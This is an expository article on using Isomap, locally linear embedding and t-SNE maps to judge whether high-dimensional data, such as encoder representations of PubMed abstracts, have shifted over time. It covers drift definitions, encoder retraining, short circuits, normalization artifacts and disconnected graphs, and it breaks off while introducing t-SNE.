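# Isomap, locally linear embedding and t-SNE for seeing whether high-dimensional data have changed over time

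## Data representations, changes of distribution and two-dimensional maps

Isomap, locally linear embedding (LLE) and t-SNE turn high-dimensional data, which describe each item with hundreds or thousands of numbers, into a two-dimensional map with one dot per item. Isomap and LLE appeared in 2000 and t-SNE in 2008, and researchers now use them to map cells, genomes, library holdings and scientific papers. Some analysts map data from an earlier and a later period and compare the dots to judge whether anything has changed. Errors can enter this comparison before the map is made, because the numbers can change for reasons unrelated to the items.

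### From a document to a list of numbers

A representation is the list of numbers that stands for one item. Some representations are direct measurements, such as the dimensions of a turtle's shell or the activity of each gene in a cell. Others come from an encoder, a trained model that turns an item into numbers. *The landscape of biomedical research* (González-Márquez, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) used PubMedBERT, a language model trained on biomedical papers, to encode the abstracts of 20,687,150 English-language articles in PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database. PubMedBERT splits an abstract into at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes 768 numbers for each token. The team represented each abstract as a point in a space with 768 axes, using only the numbers for the marker that closes the text, because in a pilot these grouped papers by discipline better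 than the numbers for the opening marker or the average over all tokens.

Unlike a shell's length, a single number in the list representing an abstract has no obvious meaning. The list is useful because papers on similar subjects end up close together. To check this, the team labelled papers by discipline using their journals' titles, then predicted each paper's label from the most common label among its ten nearest neighbours. The predictions were right 69.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% by chance and 65.2% for a representation built from weighted word counts, which had 4,679,130 columns.

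Much of the literature uses "embedding" for both the 768-number representation and the two map coordinates, so a claim about "the embedding" may be about either.

### Why people want two dimensions

Nobody can view 768 axes at once, but on a two-dimensional map people easily group nearby points and notice things they weren't looking for. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review by 21 specialists, quotes the statistician John Tukey: "the picture-examining eye is the best finder we have of the wholly unanticipated". The review's examples include clusters of retracted papers, duplicated samples, wrong labels, and batch effects (differences that come from how a laboratory processed the samples).

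The same review acknowledges that a picture can give a misleading impression that is then hard to dislodge. Critics have compared these maps to tea leaves. The review recommends using maps to generate hypotheses and testing each hypothesis by other means. That seems the right standard for questions about change, so a gap between two groups of points on a map is a reason to check the original data.

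### What it means for data to change

Two batches of documents always differ, simply because they contain different documents. The question is whether the probability distributions behind the batches differ. Write X for an item's representation and Y for a label attached to it, such as "retracted" or "not retracted". Webb, Lee and colleagues, in *Analyzing concept drift and shift from sample data*, define drift between times t and u as

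Pₜ(X, Y) ≠ Pᵤ(X, Y),

and they apply the same definition to periods, since nobody can estimate a distribution from a single instant. A difference of this kind between the data of two periods is a distribution shift.

The joint distribution factors as P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X), and either factor can change alone. When P(X) changes, different items arrive, such as more papers about vaccines. When P(Y | X) changes, the same item receives a different label, as when a journal tightens its rules and starts retracting papers it would previously have kept. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) report in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* that a change in P(X) is usually called "virtual drift" or "data drift", and a change in P(Y | X) "real drift" or "concept drift". Webb and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution and "pure concept drift" for a change in the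 conditional part, so readers have to check which sense a paper uses.

Isomap, LLE and t-SNE take only X as input. If P(Y | X) changes while P(X) stays the same, the dots on the map form the same shape in both periods, and the change can be seen only if they are coloured by label.

Hinder and colleagues define drift equivalently as statistical dependence between the data and the time of observation. On a map coloured by date, the viewer is in effect judging whether colour and position are related. A two-sample test, which tests whether two sets of data come from the same distribution, checks for the same dependence in the original data.

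Whether the data appear to have changed depends on which periods the analyst compares. In the first two weeks of a set of airline flight data, Webb and colleagues found large drift from Friday to Saturday and from Saturday to Sunday, but little between the two weeks as wholes. A map comparing Friday with Saturday would therefore have supported the opposite conclusion from a map comparing the two weeks.

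It is harder to measure the size of a change in distribution than to detect that one has occurred. Webb and colleagues measure size with the total variation distance, ½ Σ |Pₜ(z) − Pᵤ(z)| over all possible values z, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). They prove that this distance never falls as attributes are added, and they warn that with many attributes it drifts towards 1 as small differences accumulate. With 768 numbers per item, "the distributions differ" is therefore a weak finding without some account of where they differ.

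### When the encoder changes

Drift can come from the process under study, its surroundings, or the sensors that record it. An encoder is a sensor in this sense, so drift can also appear when its owners retrain or replace it.

Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *When Embedding Models Meet*, explain why even routine retraining is a problem. The loss functions that train encoders usually depend only on distances or dot products between representations. Rotating or reflecting the whole space leaves these unchanged, because (Qu)ᵀ(Qv) = uᵀv for any orthogonal matrix Q. The loss is therefore the same for every orientation, and two training runs can end in different ones. Coordinate 17 in the old version then no longer corresponds to coordinate 17 in the new one, even if no document has changed.

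A rotation does not harm a map that uses only the distances among one period's items, but it invalidates any comparison that puts the output of both encoders into one space, because the same document then appears in two places. A viewer who did not know about the retraining would think the data had changed dramatically.

When the two versions of the encoder agree on the geometry, their points can be aligned. The analyst runs some items through both encoders and uses orthogonal Procrustes to find the rotation or reflection that brings the two sets of points closest together. Maystre and colleagues prove that if the mean squared difference between the two versions' dot products is at most δ², the mean squared distance between corresponding points after alignment is at most √(2D)·δ, where D is the number of coordinates. They tested alignment on film ratings, retraining a recommendation model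 each month on the preceding six months of data. Without alignment, a search across versions failed to find similar films. Procrustes performed best among the alignment methods they compared.

Versions that differ by more than a rotation need a more flexible conversion, and the evidence that this works is mixed. In *Cross-Version Compatibility of TESSERA Embeddings Through Lightweight Translation*, Yang and Feng (2026) studied an encoder that condenses a year of satellite readings into 128 numbers for each ten-metre square of land. They trained a classifier on version 2 to recognise four kinds of land cover. It was right on 93.7% of test points with version 2 input but only 6.1% with version 1.1 input, far worse than random guessing. The software raised no error because both versions have 128 numbers. A small neural network that converted version 1.1 into version 2 brought accuracy back to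 91.7%. At 20 new sites, however, the same kind of converter reached only 59.7%. One trained at those sites reached 78.4%, even though its output was further from true version 2 on average.

It is safer to encode the data from both periods with the same encoder, if the original items are still available. Google's documentation for its text encoders, *Embeddings*, describes the spaces of two successive models as "incompatible" and tells users who upgrade to re-encode all their data.

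### Two older ways to draw a map

Principal component analysis (PCA) projects data points onto a plane. After subtracting the mean from every item, it finds the matrix T with two perpendicular unit columns that minimises Σ ‖xᵢ − TTᵀxᵢ‖², the total squared distance between the points and their projections. The columns of T are the directions in which the data vary most, and an item's place on the map is y = Tᵀx. The same T works for later items, so PCA can add them to the map without recomputing it. The share of variance the plane captures differs greatly between datasets. De Bodt and colleagues found that two components captured 49.1% of the variance in a preprocessed set of mouse brain cells and 6.6% in 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs, each represented by 768 numbers. If the paragraphs changed only in directions perpendicular to that plane, the PCA map would stay the same.

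Classical multidimensional scaling (MDS) builds a map from the distances between items, without needing their coordinates. *Central Limit Theorems for Classical Multidimensional Scaling* (2018) describes the steps. MDS squares every entry of the n × n distance matrix D to get D², then computes B = −½ P D² P, where P = I − 11ᵀ/n subtracts the average from each row and column. It then takes the eigenvectors of B with the two largest positive eigenvalues and multiplies each by the square root of its eigenvalue, which gives two coordinates for every item. With ordinary straight-line distances, the map is the same as PCA's, up to rotation and reflection. MDS also accepts other distances, and Isomap depends on this. However, distances carry no information about where the cloud lies, so moving every item by the same amount leaves D and the map unchanged.

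### Manifolds, neighbours, and local and global structure

PCA fails when the data lie on a curved surface. Meila and Zhang (2023), in *Manifold learning*, use the ethanol molecule to show how such surfaces arise. Ethanol has nine atoms, so it takes 27 numbers to give their positions. But the molecule's shape varies mainly through the rotation of two groups of atoms, and 50,000 recorded configurations lie near a two-dimensional surface shaped like a ring doughnut. Such a surface, of any number of dimensions, is called a manifold. The straight line between two configurations passes through arrangements that the molecule cannot adopt, so the geodesic distance, which is the length of the shortest path along the manifold, is a more sensible measure of how far apart they are.

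The manifold assumption is that real data lie on or near a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Even when this is true, a two-dimensional map may not represent the manifold faithfully. The surfaces of a doughnut and a globe are both two-dimensional, but neither can be laid flat without cutting it.

Since the manifold is unknown, almost every method approximates it with a neighbour graph, which links each item to items close to it in the original space. One rule links all pairs closer than a chosen radius. Another links each item to its k nearest items. A can be among B's nearest items without B being among A's, so software usually makes these links mutual. Both rules depend on the features' units. If one feature runs to 10,000 while the others run from 0 to 1, it largely determines which items are neighbours. *Manifold learning*, a guide in scikit-learn's documentation,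 therefore advises putting all features on the same scale.

The local structure of a dataset is which items are close neighbours, and its global structure is how distant groups lie relative to one another. A two-dimensional map can seldom preserve both. LLE uses each point's relation to its neighbours, Isomap is designed to preserve the geodesic distances between all pairs of points, and t-SNE focuses on neighbours and tends to bring out clusters. De Bodt and colleagues scored six methods on four datasets and found that t-SNE preserved local structure best, while PCA and MDS preserved global structure best. However, PCA and MDS produced blurred maps of the Wikipedia paragraphs with little useful structure, so a good global score does not guarantee an informative map.

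### Four simple changes and three ways to map them

Real shifts are mixtures, but four simple changes in P(X) are enough to show what each kind of map can reveal.

| Change | The later period, starting from the earlier one | Distances inside the later period |
|---|---|---|
| Every item moves by the same amount | x becomes x + v | Unchanged |
| The data spread out | x becomes m + c(x − m), with m the mean and c > 1 | All grow by the factor c |
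| The groups change in relative size | The same groups, in different shares | Unchanged within and between groups, but more pairs fall in the larger ones |
| A new group appears | (1 − ε) of the old distribution plus ε of a new one | Unchanged among the old groups, with new distances to the newcomers |

A faulty sensor that adds a constant to each reading shifts every point by the same amount. A journal's papers would spread out if it kept its central topic but published increasingly varied work around it. Neither change affects a graph of k nearest neighbours within the later period, because moving or uniformly stretching the cloud preserves the order of the distances. A graph that links points within a fixed radius does lose links when the cloud is stretched.

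The PubMed map contains real examples of the other two changes, a shift in the balance between groups and the appearance of a new one. Its neuroscience papers fall into a cellular and molecular region, where papers are older on average, and a cognitive and behavioural region, where they are newer. This suggested that the balance between the subfields had shifted. González-Márquez and colleagues confirmed in the original 768-dimensional space that, since the 1970s, neuroscience papers have had fewer neighbours in physiology and pharmacology and more in psychiatry, psychology and computation. The new group was Covid-19. Of 132,802 papers on the disease, 59.3% sat together on one island of the map. In the original space, 80.6% of the nearest neighbours of Covid-19 papers were also about Covid-19, while the equivalent figure for HIV/AIDS papers was 63.9%.

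An analyst with two periods of data can map them in three ways. A separate fit computes one map for each period. A joint fit pools the items of both periods, computes a single map and colours the dots by period, much as the PubMed team coloured theirs by year. A frozen map is fitted to the earlier period and kept fixed while later items are projected onto it. *Semantic maps and metrics for science using deep transformer encoders* (2021) used this kind of projection to place the papers of 2009 on a map fitted to 100,000 randomly chosen PubMed abstracts.

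## How Isomap and locally linear embedding build a map

The method used to flatten the data determines which differences between two periods remain visible on a separate, joint or frozen map. Isomap and LLE both start from the neighbour graph and finish by computing the eigenvectors of a matrix. Isomap measures the distance along the graph between every pair of items, while LLE records only each item's position relative to its immediate neighbours.

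### Isomap: neighbours, paths, map

Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford (2000), in *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, presented Isomap as classical MDS applied to estimated geodesic distances instead of straight-line ones. A small patch of a smooth surface is nearly flat, so the straight-line distance between close neighbours almost equals the geodesic distance. Between distant items, the straight-line distance can be much shorter than the geodesic distance. Isomap therefore uses only the short distances and adds them up to estimate the long ones.

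1. Build the neighbour graph, either with a radius ε or with K nearest neighbours. Give each link the length d(i, j), the distance between items i and j in the original space.
2. Find the shortest path between every pair. Start with path length d_G(i, j) = d(i, j) for linked pairs and infinity for all others. Then take each item k in turn and replace every entry with min{d_G(i, j), d_G(i, k) + d_G(k, j)}, which shortens any route that improves by passing through k.
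3. Run classical MDS with the matrix D_G of path lengths in place of D, so that B = −½ P D_G² P. The eigenvectors of B give the map coordinates as before.

Isomap's only setting is ε or K. It has no random start, and its last step finds the global minimum of the mismatch between the matrix B and the corresponding matrix for distances on the map.

Suppose five items lie on half a circle of radius 1, spaced 45 degrees apart. Adjacent items are 2 sin 22.5° = 0.765 apart, and items two steps apart are 1.414 apart. With ε = 1.1, the graph links only adjacent items, so the shortest path from one end to the other is 4 × 0.765 = 3.06. This is less than 3% short of the geodesic distance, which is the arc length of 3.14, while the straight line between the ends is only 2 long. Isomap's map is a row of five evenly spaced dots, which reproduces all ten path lengths exactly. Classical MDS on the straight-line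 distances would have returned the half circle unchanged.

Isomap requires a lot of computation because it finds a path length for every pair of points. For the 20.7 million abstracts on the PubMed map, the matrix of path lengths would have about 430 trillion entries. Landmark and streaming versions, which matter for placing new items on an old map, avoid most of this computation.

### What Isomap recovers, and under what conditions

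Tenenbaum and colleagues' standard test was the "Swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled into a spiral, so that points on adjacent layers are close in space but far apart along the sheet. With 1,000 points and K = 7, Isomap unrolled it. They measured the fit by the residual variance, 1 − R², where R is the correlation between the path lengths and the distances on the map. As they added dimensions to the map, Isomap's residual variance stopped falling at two, the correct number. PCA and MDS tended to overestimate the dimension.

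They also tested Isomap on 698 pictures of a rendered face, each a list of 4,096 pixel values, in which the pose and lighting varied. With K = 6, Isomap produced three coordinates that each tracked one source of variation. The correlations were 0.99 for left-right pose, 0.90 for up-down pose and 0.92 for the direction of the light, although the pictures were unlabelled and in no particular order. This was a favourable test because exactly three things varied and the researchers knew what they were. Tenenbaum and colleagues also mapped 1,000 handwritten 2s, which have no clear manifold geometry. The two main coordinates corresponded to the bottom loop and the top arch of the digit, but there was no known answer to check them against. Representations of documents are more like the handwritten 2s than the faces in this respect.

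De Silva and Tenenbaum, in *Global Versus Local Methods in Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, state a theorem that guarantees Isomap's accuracy under certain conditions. Suppose the items come from a bounded convex region of flat space, and the high-dimensional data are an isometric copy of that region, bent like a sheet of paper but not stretched. Then, for a suitable ε or K and a large enough sample, all recovered distances are simultaneously within a factor of 1 ± λ of the true ones, with probability at least 1 − μ.

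Each condition excludes some real data. A convex region contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the sheet has a hole, some paths must go round it, so their lengths overstate the flat distances and the map stretches the hole. A hemisphere or the surface of a doughnut is not an isometric copy of any flat region. Isomap still returns the flat layout with the smallest mismatch for these surfaces, but no flat layout can preserve all the distances along them.

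The sample size depends on the shape of the manifold. Isomap's proof uses its minimum radius of curvature r₀, which is small when the surface curls tightly, and its minimum branch separation s₀. Saidi, Hickok and Blumberg (2024), in *Recovering Manifold Structure Using Ollivier-Ricci Curvature*, define s₀ as the largest number such that any two points closer than s₀ in space are at most πr₀ apart along the manifold. On a Swiss roll it is roughly the gap between layers. To keep path lengths from falling short by more than a fraction λ₁, the radius must satisfy

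ε ≤ (2/π) r₀ √(24λ₁) and ε < s₀.

To keep them from running long by more than a fraction λ₂, the items must be dense enough that a path can follow the geodesic closely. The required density is

α > log[V / (μ η (λ₂ε/16)ᵈ)] / (η (λ₂ε/8)ᵈ),

where d is the dimension of the manifold, V its volume and η the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions.

For the half circle, a tolerance of 5% in each direction gives ε ≤ 0.70, and 95% confidence then requires about 3,500 items. For a half cylinder one unit wide, which has the same curvature but two dimensions, the formula requires about 800,000. The bound is very conservative, since five well-placed items came within 3%, but the increase from one dimension to two shows why Tenenbaum and colleagues warned that the necessary sample "may be impractically large" for some data.

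### Short circuits

The condition ε < s₀ guards against Isomap's best-known failure, the short circuit, which is a link between places that are close in space but far apart along the manifold. If a sixth item is added at the centre of the half circle, it is at distance 1 from each of the other five, so with ε = 1.1 the graph links it to all of them. The shortest path between the two ends now runs through the centre, and its length drops from 3.06 to 2. The path lengths for the two pairs that were three steps apart also drop, from 2.30 to 2. Classical MDS on the new path lengths bends the row of dots back into an arch with its ends about 2 apart.

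Balasubramanian and Schwartz (2002), in *The Isomap Algorithm and Topological Stability*, argued that this makes Isomap unreliable. Using the published code and a 1,000-point Swiss roll, they obtained a good map with ε = 5. When they added random noise to each coordinate, with a standard deviation of 2% of the shortest side of the box enclosing the data, the new map had gross folds. Noise of 1% also led to failures. They argued that a much smaller ε does not solve the problem, because it can break the manifold into disconnected regions, and that choosing the right size requires already knowing the shape that Isomap is meant to discover. They added that researchers had been using the same basic idea, combining geodesic distances with MDS, to flatten the surface of the brain since 1989.

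In a reply published alongside the comment, Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford defended Isomap's novelty by pointing out that brain flattening starts from a mesh that already specifies which points are connected, while Isomap starts from unorganised points. On stability, they found that the noise was about 7.5% of the gap between layers, and that ε between 4.3 and 4.6 gave a correct map of the same noisy data. They also proposed a way to choose ε without knowing the shape, which is to try many values and compute two numbers for each: the share of items outside the largest connected piece of the graph, and the residual variance of the map. The share rises if ε is too small, and the residual variance rises if ε is too large. The usable range was 3.5 to 6.2 on the clean roll and 3.5 to 4.6 on the noisy one. Within the noisy roll's range, the residual variance was at most 0.01, compared with 0.25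 at ε = 5.

With this procedure, Isomap tolerated noise up to about 12% of the gap between layers with 1,000 points, and up to 20% with 2,000 points. The reply conceded that robustness remained an unsolved problem at higher noise levels, where a smaller ε no longer removes the short circuits.

The comment is right that a few links can ruin a map, but the reply shows that on the Swiss roll the analyst has a warning sign. I expect that sign to be much weaker for representations of text or cells, which probably vary in more than two dimensions. A two-dimensional map of such data has a high residual variance at every ε, so a short circuit stands out less. At ε = 5, the same surface gave a correct map without noise and a folded one with it. An analyst who kept one setting for both periods could therefore see a dramatic change when only the measurement error had grown.

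More recent work tries to delete short circuits from the graph. Length is a poor guide to which links to remove: *Sobolev–Ricci Curvature* (2026) tested several pruning rules and found that distance alone did not reliably separate short circuits from good links. Saidi and colleagues look instead at the neighbours of a link's two ends, x and y. They compute the link's Ollivier-Ricci curvature,

κ(x, y) = 1 − W(μₓ, μᵧ) / d_G(x, y),

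where W is the average distance needed to move x's other neighbours onto y's by the cheapest route, counting every link as length 1. If the link lies along the surface, the two sets of neighbours are close together and κ is high. If it is a short circuit, the only quick way from one set to the other is back to x, across the link and out again, which takes three steps and gives κ = 1 − 3 = −2, the lowest possible value.

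Their algorithm sets aside every link with a curvature near −1 or below, then measures the path between its ends through the remaining graph. It deletes the link if that path is long and otherwise restores it. The check is necessary because good links can also have very negative curvature. They proved that as noise shrinks to zero, the probability that every short circuit has a curvature of −1 or below approaches 1.

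### LLE: rebuilding each item from its neighbours

*Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction by Locally Linear Embedding* (Roweis and Saul, 2000) introduced locally linear embedding (LLE) in the same issue of *Science* as Isomap. LLE describes each item as a weighted average of its neighbours, then looks for a flat layout in which the same averages hold. Unlike Isomap, it does not estimate distances between far-apart items.

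After finding each item's K nearest neighbours, LLE chooses weights Wᵢⱼ that minimise the total reconstruction error,

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ‖²,

under two restrictions. Wᵢⱼ is zero unless j is a neighbour of i, and the weights for each item sum to one.

Suppose an item is at position 1 on a line, with neighbours at 0 and 3. The weights that reconstruct the item from its neighbours must satisfy w₁ · 0 + w₂ · 3 = 1 and w₁ + w₂ = 1, so w₁ = 2/3 and w₂ = 1/3. Doubling every position and then adding 10 moves the item to 12 and its neighbours to 10 and 16. The same weights still reconstruct the item, since (2/3) · 10 + (1/3) · 16 = 12. Doubling multiplies both sides of the first equation by 2, and the shift adds 10 to both sides because the weights sum to one. Rotating the neighbourhood also leaves the weights unchanged.

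LLE works because of this invariance. If the manifold is smooth and well sampled, each small neighbourhood is nearly flat, and rotating, shifting and rescaling it is enough to lay it on a plane. The weights from the original space should therefore also describe the neighbourhood on the map. But the weights also stay the same when all the data shift or expand uniformly, so fitting LLE separately to each period won't show either change.

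To compute the weights for an item x, the software forms the K × K matrix Gⱼₖ = (x − xⱼ) · (x − xₖ), solves Σₖ Gⱼₖ wₖ = 1 for every j, and rescales the result to sum to one. When there are more neighbours than coordinates, many sets of weights fit perfectly. For example, an item at the centre of a diamond is the average of all four corners, but also of either pair of opposite corners. *Think Globally, Fit Locally* (Saul and Roweis, 2003) resolves this by adding a small amount to the diagonal of G, which favours equal weights. The problem seldom arises in data with hundreds of coordinates and a dozen or so neighbours per item.

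The original data play no further part. LLE now holds the weights fixed and chooses map positions yᵢ that minimise

Φ(Y) = Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ yⱼ‖².

Putting every dot in the same place would make Φ zero, because the weights sum to one. To prevent this, LLE requires the map to be centred on the origin and to satisfy (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢyᵢᵀ = I, where N is the number of items and I is the identity matrix. The two coordinates must then be uncorrelated, each with a variance of one. The smallest eigenvalue of M = (I − W)ᵀ(I − W) is 0, and its eigenvector gives every item the same value, so LLE discards it. The eigenvectors with the next two smallest eigenvalues give the coordinates of the best layout. Most entries of M are zero, so the calculation needs much less computing than Isomap's.

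Each weight is local, but neighbourhoods overlap, so the eigenvectors depend on the whole connected dataset. Saul and Roweis demonstrated this with 961 images of one face at different positions on a background of random noise. Each image had 3,009 pixels, but only the horizontal and vertical position of the face varied consistently. With K = 4, LLE mapped images that had the face in a corner to the corners of the map, while PCA did not keep similar images together. Roweis and Saul also applied LLE to 5,000 words, each represented by its counts in 31,000 encyclopedia articles, and found that words used in similar contexts ended up close together.

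### The price of unit variance

The assumptions behind LLE's variance constraint matter to anyone who wants to read size or shape from the map, although Saul and Roweis call them "rather mild". If items are spread evenly over a strip 6 units long and 1 unit wide, their variance is 3 along the strip and 1/12 across it. To make both variances equal to one, LLE must divide the length by √3 and multiply the width by √12, which makes both sides 3.46 units long. The strip becomes a square, as would a strip of any other proportions for which LLE works correctly.

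Goldberg, Zakai and colleagues (2008), in *Manifold Learning: The Price of Normalization*, ran this example with local tangent space alignment, a relative of LLE with the same constraint, and got a roughly square map. The map distorted even close neighbourhoods, and for the item they examined in detail, fewer than half of its eight nearest neighbours were still among its nearest on the map.

The constraint can also produce structure that is not in the data. In *Grouping and dimensionality reduction by locally linear embedding*, Polito and Perona applied LLE to points on a straight line in three dimensions. The one-dimensional map was correct, but the two-dimensional map showed an arbitrary curve, because the second coordinate must have a variance of one even though the points vary in only one dimension.

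For sheets that really are two-dimensional, Goldberg and colleagues worked out when LLE cannot be expected to recover the shape. They compared the cost Φ of two maps. Y is the faithful one, the original sheet rescaled to unit variance in both directions. Z discards the short direction. Its horizontal coordinate is each item's position along the sheet, and its vertical coordinate is the same position folded at the middle, so the sheet collapses into a V-shaped line. Both satisfy the constraint. They proved that the collapsed map costs less, Φ(Z) < Φ(Y), whenever

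(κ²/ρ²) · (ē₁ + (|N₀|/N) · c · r²) < ē₂/τ².

In this formula, ē₁ and ē₂ are the average reconstruction errors along the long and short directions, and τ is the standard deviation along the short one. The share of neighbourhoods that straddle the fold is |N₀|/N, r is the largest radius among them, and c is a constant that depends on the algorithm. The numbers κ and ρ balance the two arms of the V and give it unit variance. If the items are spread fairly symmetrically and the errors in the two directions are similar, a simpler condition is enough:

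σ/τ > 4 · (1 + (|N₀|/N) · c · r² / (√2 · ē₂)),

where σ is the standard deviation along the long direction. The sheet must therefore be more than four times as long as it is wide, with an extra allowance for the crease. The reason is that stretching the narrow direction to unit variance magnifies its errors by 1/τ², while the fold adds errors only near the middle.

The inequality shows that the faithful map does not have the lowest error, though it does not prove that LLE will return the V. But when the gap in error is large, a map resembling the original is unlikely. In tests with K = 8, the researchers stretched a 1,600-point Swiss roll to three times its width. They also took 900 images of a globe, from 30 horizontal and 30 vertical angles, and kept a 30-by-10 strip. LLE and four related methods collapsed the elongated data.

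An exception arises when the data are already flat and two-dimensional and each item has at least three neighbours. LLE without the diagonal correction can then rebuild every item perfectly from its neighbours, so the faithful map has zero error. Goldberg and colleagues found that LLE roughly recovered a flat grid about twice as long as it was wide with 4, 8, 16 and 64 neighbours, but failed with 4 and 8 when they scattered points at random over the same area. For curved surfaces, the errors shrink as the sample grows and the neighbourhoods get smaller, so LLE can in principle succeed. Noise prevents this, because a neighbourhood smaller than the noise no longer looks like a flat patch. If the data are noisy and the sheet is long enough, more data may never help.

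Laplacian eigenmaps, another method in the same family, can collapse a sheet into a curve. On a grid, this happens when the length is more than about twice the width. Goldberg and colleagues tested the method on two nearly identical grids, 81 by 41 and 81 by 39. It mapped the wider one as a sheet and the narrower one as a curve. If a dataset's proportions drifted slowly across such a threshold, its maps would change suddenly.

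### How many neighbours LLE needs

The inventors of Isomap and LLE disagree about how sensitive LLE is to K. De Silva and Tenenbaum ran LLE on a 2,000-point Swiss roll with K = 18, 14, 10 and 6 and called it "unstable". Saul and Roweis ran it on an S-shaped sheet with twelve values of K from 5 to 60 and found the map reliable over a wide range, breaking down only when K was too small or too large.

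These findings are compatible, because the layers of a Swiss roll leave less room for error than an S-shaped surface does. De Silva and Tenenbaum's comparison with Isomap is also weaker evidence against LLE than it looks, because they kept Isomap's K at 8 and varied the number of landmark points, which mainly affects speed. They acknowledged that K plays a different role in LLE. Isomap recovered the roll only if K was not too large. Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford had already reported a similar weakness in both methods. With ε = 5.5, LLE mapped the clean Swiss roll correctly but made substantial errors on the noisy one.

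Isomap and LLE tend to fail in different ways. Saul and Roweis explain that LLE's most common error is to put distant items close together, because its objective function does not penalize this. Overlap between two groups on an LLE map is therefore weak evidence that they are similar. Saul and Roweis suggest checking whether items that are close on the map are also close in the original data. Isomap tends to keep distant items apart but lose local detail, because long distances dominate its objective function.

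### When the graph falls into pieces

A small K or ε avoids short circuits but can split the graph into disconnected pieces. When comparing periods, a new group of items may be far enough from everything else to form its own piece. Most of the nearest neighbours of Covid-19 papers in PubMed were also about Covid-19. If all of them had been, and no other paper had a Covid-19 paper among its nearest neighbours, the Covid-19 papers would have been disconnected from the rest of the graph.

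In Isomap, the path length between two disconnected pieces of the neighbourhood graph is infinite, and MDS cannot use an infinite distance. Tenenbaum and colleagues treat the items outside the largest piece as outliers and delete them. This is reasonable for a few stray points, but in a joint fit of two periods it could remove the items that are new. An analyst should count how many items from each period the software has dropped before interpreting the map.

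LLE keeps all the items but loses the shape of the groups. Polito and Perona proved that when the graph has m separate pieces, M has at least m eigenvalues equal to zero, and their eigenvectors can be chosen to equal 1 on one piece and 0 on all the others. LLE builds its map from the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, so these displace the ones that describe the data within each piece. With three or more pieces, a two-dimensional map normally reduces every group to a single dot.

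The positions of those dots follow from the variance constraint. Suppose one of two groups contains a share p of the items. A coordinate that is constant within each group, with mean 0 and variance 1, must place that group at √((1 − p)/p) and the other at −√(p/(1 − p)). Groups of equal size sit at 1 and −1. If the first group shrinks to a tenth of the items, it moves to 3 and the other to −0.33. The positions don't depend on the true distance between the groups, so the dots move when the shares change but not when the groups drift apart.

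Polito and Perona used the zero eigenvalues of M to count groups. On a parabola broken into three parts, M had six eigenvalues close to zero, and the eigenvectors for three of them took only a few distinct values, which is one sign that there are three groups. They calculated the dimension of each group by dividing the number of zeros by the number of groups and subtracting one. This gave 6/3 − 1 = 1, which is correct for a curve. Saul and Roweis prefer to find the pieces directly from the graph and run LLE on each one, or to choose neighbours differently so that the graph is connected.

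LLE can also produce poor maps when parts of the data are only weakly connected. Saul and Roweis tested it on points filling a barbell, two thick ends joined by a thin bar. Most settings gave a poor map, and they got a reasonable one only after careful tuning, with K = 24. They suggest that the barbell is better described as several manifolds of different dimensions. Data from two periods joined by a few transitional items could cause a similar problem.

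### Uneven density

Both methods work best when items cover the manifold evenly. Where items are sparse, the K nearest neighbours lie further away, so links are longer and more likely to cut across a fold. If neighbours are instead chosen within a fixed radius, sparse regions lose their links and may become disconnected from the rest. Isomap's guarantee still holds for uneven data, but the sample may have to be much larger.

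De Silva and Tenenbaum used a fishbowl, a sphere with its top removed, to separate the effect of density from that of shape. They placed 2,000 points on it in three different ways and ran each method with K = 15.

| How the points fall on the bowl | Isomap | LLE | Conformal Isomap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over a flat disk, then projected onto the bowl, which crowds them near the rim | Fails | Recovers the disk | Recovers the disk |
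| Evenly over the bowl itself | Fails | Wrong connections and distorted distances | Fails |
| Concentrated off-centre on the disk, then projected | Not described | Wrong connections and distorted distances | Correct connections |

No flat map can preserve the distances on a curved bowl, so Isomap's failure follows from its conditions. LLE's results are more worrying for comparisons over time, because the surface is the same in every row and LLE still succeeded or failed depending on how the points were distributed over it. If the mix of items changes between periods but the range of possible items does not, LLE can produce maps with different connections.

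Conformal Isomap, which de Silva and Tenenbaum introduced in the same paper, changes one step of the algorithm. It applies to surfaces that are stretched by different amounts in different places but keep their angles, as a Mercator map does. It divides the length of each link by a measure of the local spacing,

‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ / √(M(i) · M(j)),

where M(i) is the average distance from item i to its K nearest neighbours. A link of length 0.2 in a region where neighbours are typically 0.2 apart gets length 1, and so does a link of length 0.05 where they are typically 0.05 apart. If the items were evenly spread before the stretching, this cancels it. They tested the method on 2,000 artificial images of a face that varied in pose and in distance from the camera. Isomap's map narrowed as the face moved away and LLE's was highly distorted, while conformal Isomap separated pose from distance cleanly.

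The correction assumes that the items were evenly spread to begin with. If they were not, conformal Isomap treats a real difference in density as stretching. For example, if a group on a two-dimensional surface doubles its number of items between two periods but covers the same area, the spacing between neighbours falls by a factor of √2. The rescaled paths across the group become √2 times as long, so the later map shows a larger group.

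## How t-SNE builds a map

Isomap and LLE treat any two items as either neighbours or not, so one wrong link between items can fold the map and a missing link can cut off a group. t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) instead gives every pair of items a probability, which is high for close pairs and almost zero for distant ones. It then scatters dots on a plane and moves them in small steps until probabilities computed from the dots resemble those computed from the items. Van der Maaten and Hinton presented t-SNE in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008) as an improvement on stochastic neighbour embedding (SNE), which Hinton and Roweis published in 2002.

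### From distances to probabilities

t-SNE centres a Gaussian bell curve on each item i and converts the distance to every other item j into a probability:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²),

where the sum covers every item k except i. Suppose an item has three others at squared distances 1, 2 and 4, and that 2σᵢ² = 1. The exponentials are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.018, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. A wider curve, with 2σᵢ² = 4, spreads the probability more evenly, at 0.444, 0.346 and 0.210.

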